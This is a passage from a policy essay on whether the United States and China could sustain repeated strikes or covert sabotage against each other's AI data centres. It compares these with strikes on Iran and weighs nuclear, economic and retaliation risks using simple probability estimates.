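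If each side instead lost the same share of its capacity, both programs would slow down but the ratio between them would stay the same. A government worried about being dominated would gain nothing, while one worried about losing control of AI might gain some time. The second government could, however, have asked for a mutual slowdown without any strikes.

Neither country can count on a taboo against attacking data centres. The Intercept (2026) described Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's sites in the Gulf as the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. According to Brookings, Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards chose the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Many large American cloud companies work for the Pentagon, so an enemy could use the same reason to justify attacking their data centres.

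Supporters of MAIM can answer that it depends on mutual exposure, because each country restrains itself to protect its own projects. This is a reasonable argument for threatening strikes, but also against ever carrying them out, let alone routinely, and a rival that realizes this may not be deterred.

### How would strikes on China differ from strikes on Iran?

Israel and the United States have carried out at least two large rounds of attacks on Iran. Several conditions that made this possible would be missing in a conflict with China.

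| | Strikes on Iran | American strikes on Chinese AI sites |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation | None possible so far | Several hundred warheads, with missiles that can reach American cities |
| What the attacker exposes | Bases in the region, Israeli cities, Gulf shipping | Its own cities, power grid, networks and data centres |
| Economic dependence | Little trade with the target, but heavy global dependence on the Strait of Hormuz | Extensive trade with the target, which refines most of the world's rare-earth metals; advanced chips come from Taiwan |
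| Visibility of the program | Known plants, uncertain uranium stock, deep tunnels | Large buildings easy to see, but their work and copies of the weights are not |

Nuclear weapons make the largest difference, though people disagree about how much security they will provide once AI is advanced. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, because American nuclear deterrence keeps the country secure. If that is right, the United States has little reason to strike Chinese AI programs. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by revealing the positions of submarines and mobile launchers, or by making missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. A state that believed this was about to happen might accept a very dangerous war to prevent it.

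The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But the United States attacked neither the Soviet nor the Chinese nuclear program, although it expected each rival to gain a weapon that could destroy American cities. This restraint is some evidence that leaders hold back from preventive war even when the stakes are very high. Holding back would be harder if leaders expected a weapon to give one side lasting control over the other.

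Repeating the strikes makes the nuclear risk much harder to justify. Suppose a nuclear war would be twice as bad as living under a dominant rival, and each round of strikes has a 3% chance of causing one. A single round is worth its risk only if it lowers the chance of domination by more than six percentage points, which is conceivable if the delay lets the attacker finish its own AI program first. Ten rounds would carry a 26% chance of nuclear war, so together they would have to lower the chance of domination by about 53 points. Few estimates of that chance are high enough to allow so large a reduction.

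The attacker's exposure to retaliation also matters. Iran struck bases, ships and cities across the Gulf, and American deaths stayed in the tens at most. China could attack the continental United States without using nuclear weapons, for instance by targeting American power and communications networks. Voters could then feel the war at home within hours, and the president would have much less control over when a round of fighting ended. Even against Iran, which has a far weaker military, the United States has not managed to stop the fighting since February.

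China has economic leverage because of what it makes and buys, whereas Iran's comes from its location, which lets it threaten other countries' oil. A long conflict with China might also reach Taiwan, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as central to AI chip production. An American campaign to slow China's AI program could therefore cut off chips for America's own program, which might lose more from the interruption because it is larger and growing faster.

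Visibility is the one apparent advantage of attacking AI programs, and it would mostly help with the first round of strikes. American satellites can find a gigawatt data centre in open country more easily than they can find centrifuges in a mountain. After the first round, the attacker would be looking for surviving chips in ordinary buildings and for copies of a file. That search would resemble the inspectors' search for Iran's missing uranium, but it would be harder because files can be copied.

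The comparison so far has treated the United States as the attacker, but the United States currently has the weaker motive. Chan puts China's best models several months or more behind America's, so a Chinese government that took superintelligence seriously would have more reason to strike first. Judging by Stokes's findings, it is unclear whether China does take it seriously. China may have the stronger strategic reason to threaten sabotage but be less convinced than the United States that the race is about superintelligence. This would help explain why MAIM's threat has had no visible effect on American spending.

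For these reasons, repeated open strikes between the two countries seem very unlikely to stay limited. A single strike might stay limited if it were small and both governments badly wanted to stop. A policy of striking every year or two would need those conditions to hold each time, and the opponent would have spent the time between strikes preparing its response.

### Could covert sabotage continue for years?

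Secret sabotage is easier to repeat. The victim may not notice it or may not know whom to blame, and a government that does know can pretend not to, to avoid having to respond. Stokes judges that cyberattacks might not bring large-scale retaliation, which fits the superpowers' experience of covert contests in the Cold War. But he isn't certain, and nobody has tested this judgement on a program that a great power considered vital.

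Covert sabotage can achieve something more modest. Suppose each operation sets the rival back three months, and the attacker needs a year to find a new way in because the victim closes the old one, as Iran did after it found Stuxnet. The rival then makes nine months' progress every year. After four years it is a year behind where it would have been, and an attacker that began six months ahead is now 18 months ahead, if nobody has sabotaged its program too. This would be valuable in a close race. But a standing strike policy is supposed to keep the rival's capacity below a fixed level, and sabotage at this rate would not do that, because the rival's program still grows every year.

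The risk of exposure also grows with each operation. If the victim has a 20% chance of tracing each one, it has a 59% chance of tracing at least one of the four. Exposure would give the victim a reason to retaliate in kind and evidence to show its allies, though it need not lead to war.

Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. To get a rival to stop racing, a state has to let the rival know that its program was sabotaged because it was racing. Otherwise the rival may blame bad luck or its own engineers and carry on. But claiming responsibility, even privately, gives up much of the deniability that made the operation safe to repeat. Governments could drop hints instead, but hints are easy to misread, especially between two countries whose training runs also fail by accident.

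Covert sabotage between the United States and China, unlike bombing, could probably continue for years without a wider war, as long as each operation stayed small, killed nobody and avoided the power grid and the armed forces. It would be closer to ordinary espionage than to periodic military strikes. If both countries did it equally well, neither would gain on the other, and both would lose ground to anyone they were not sabotaging.
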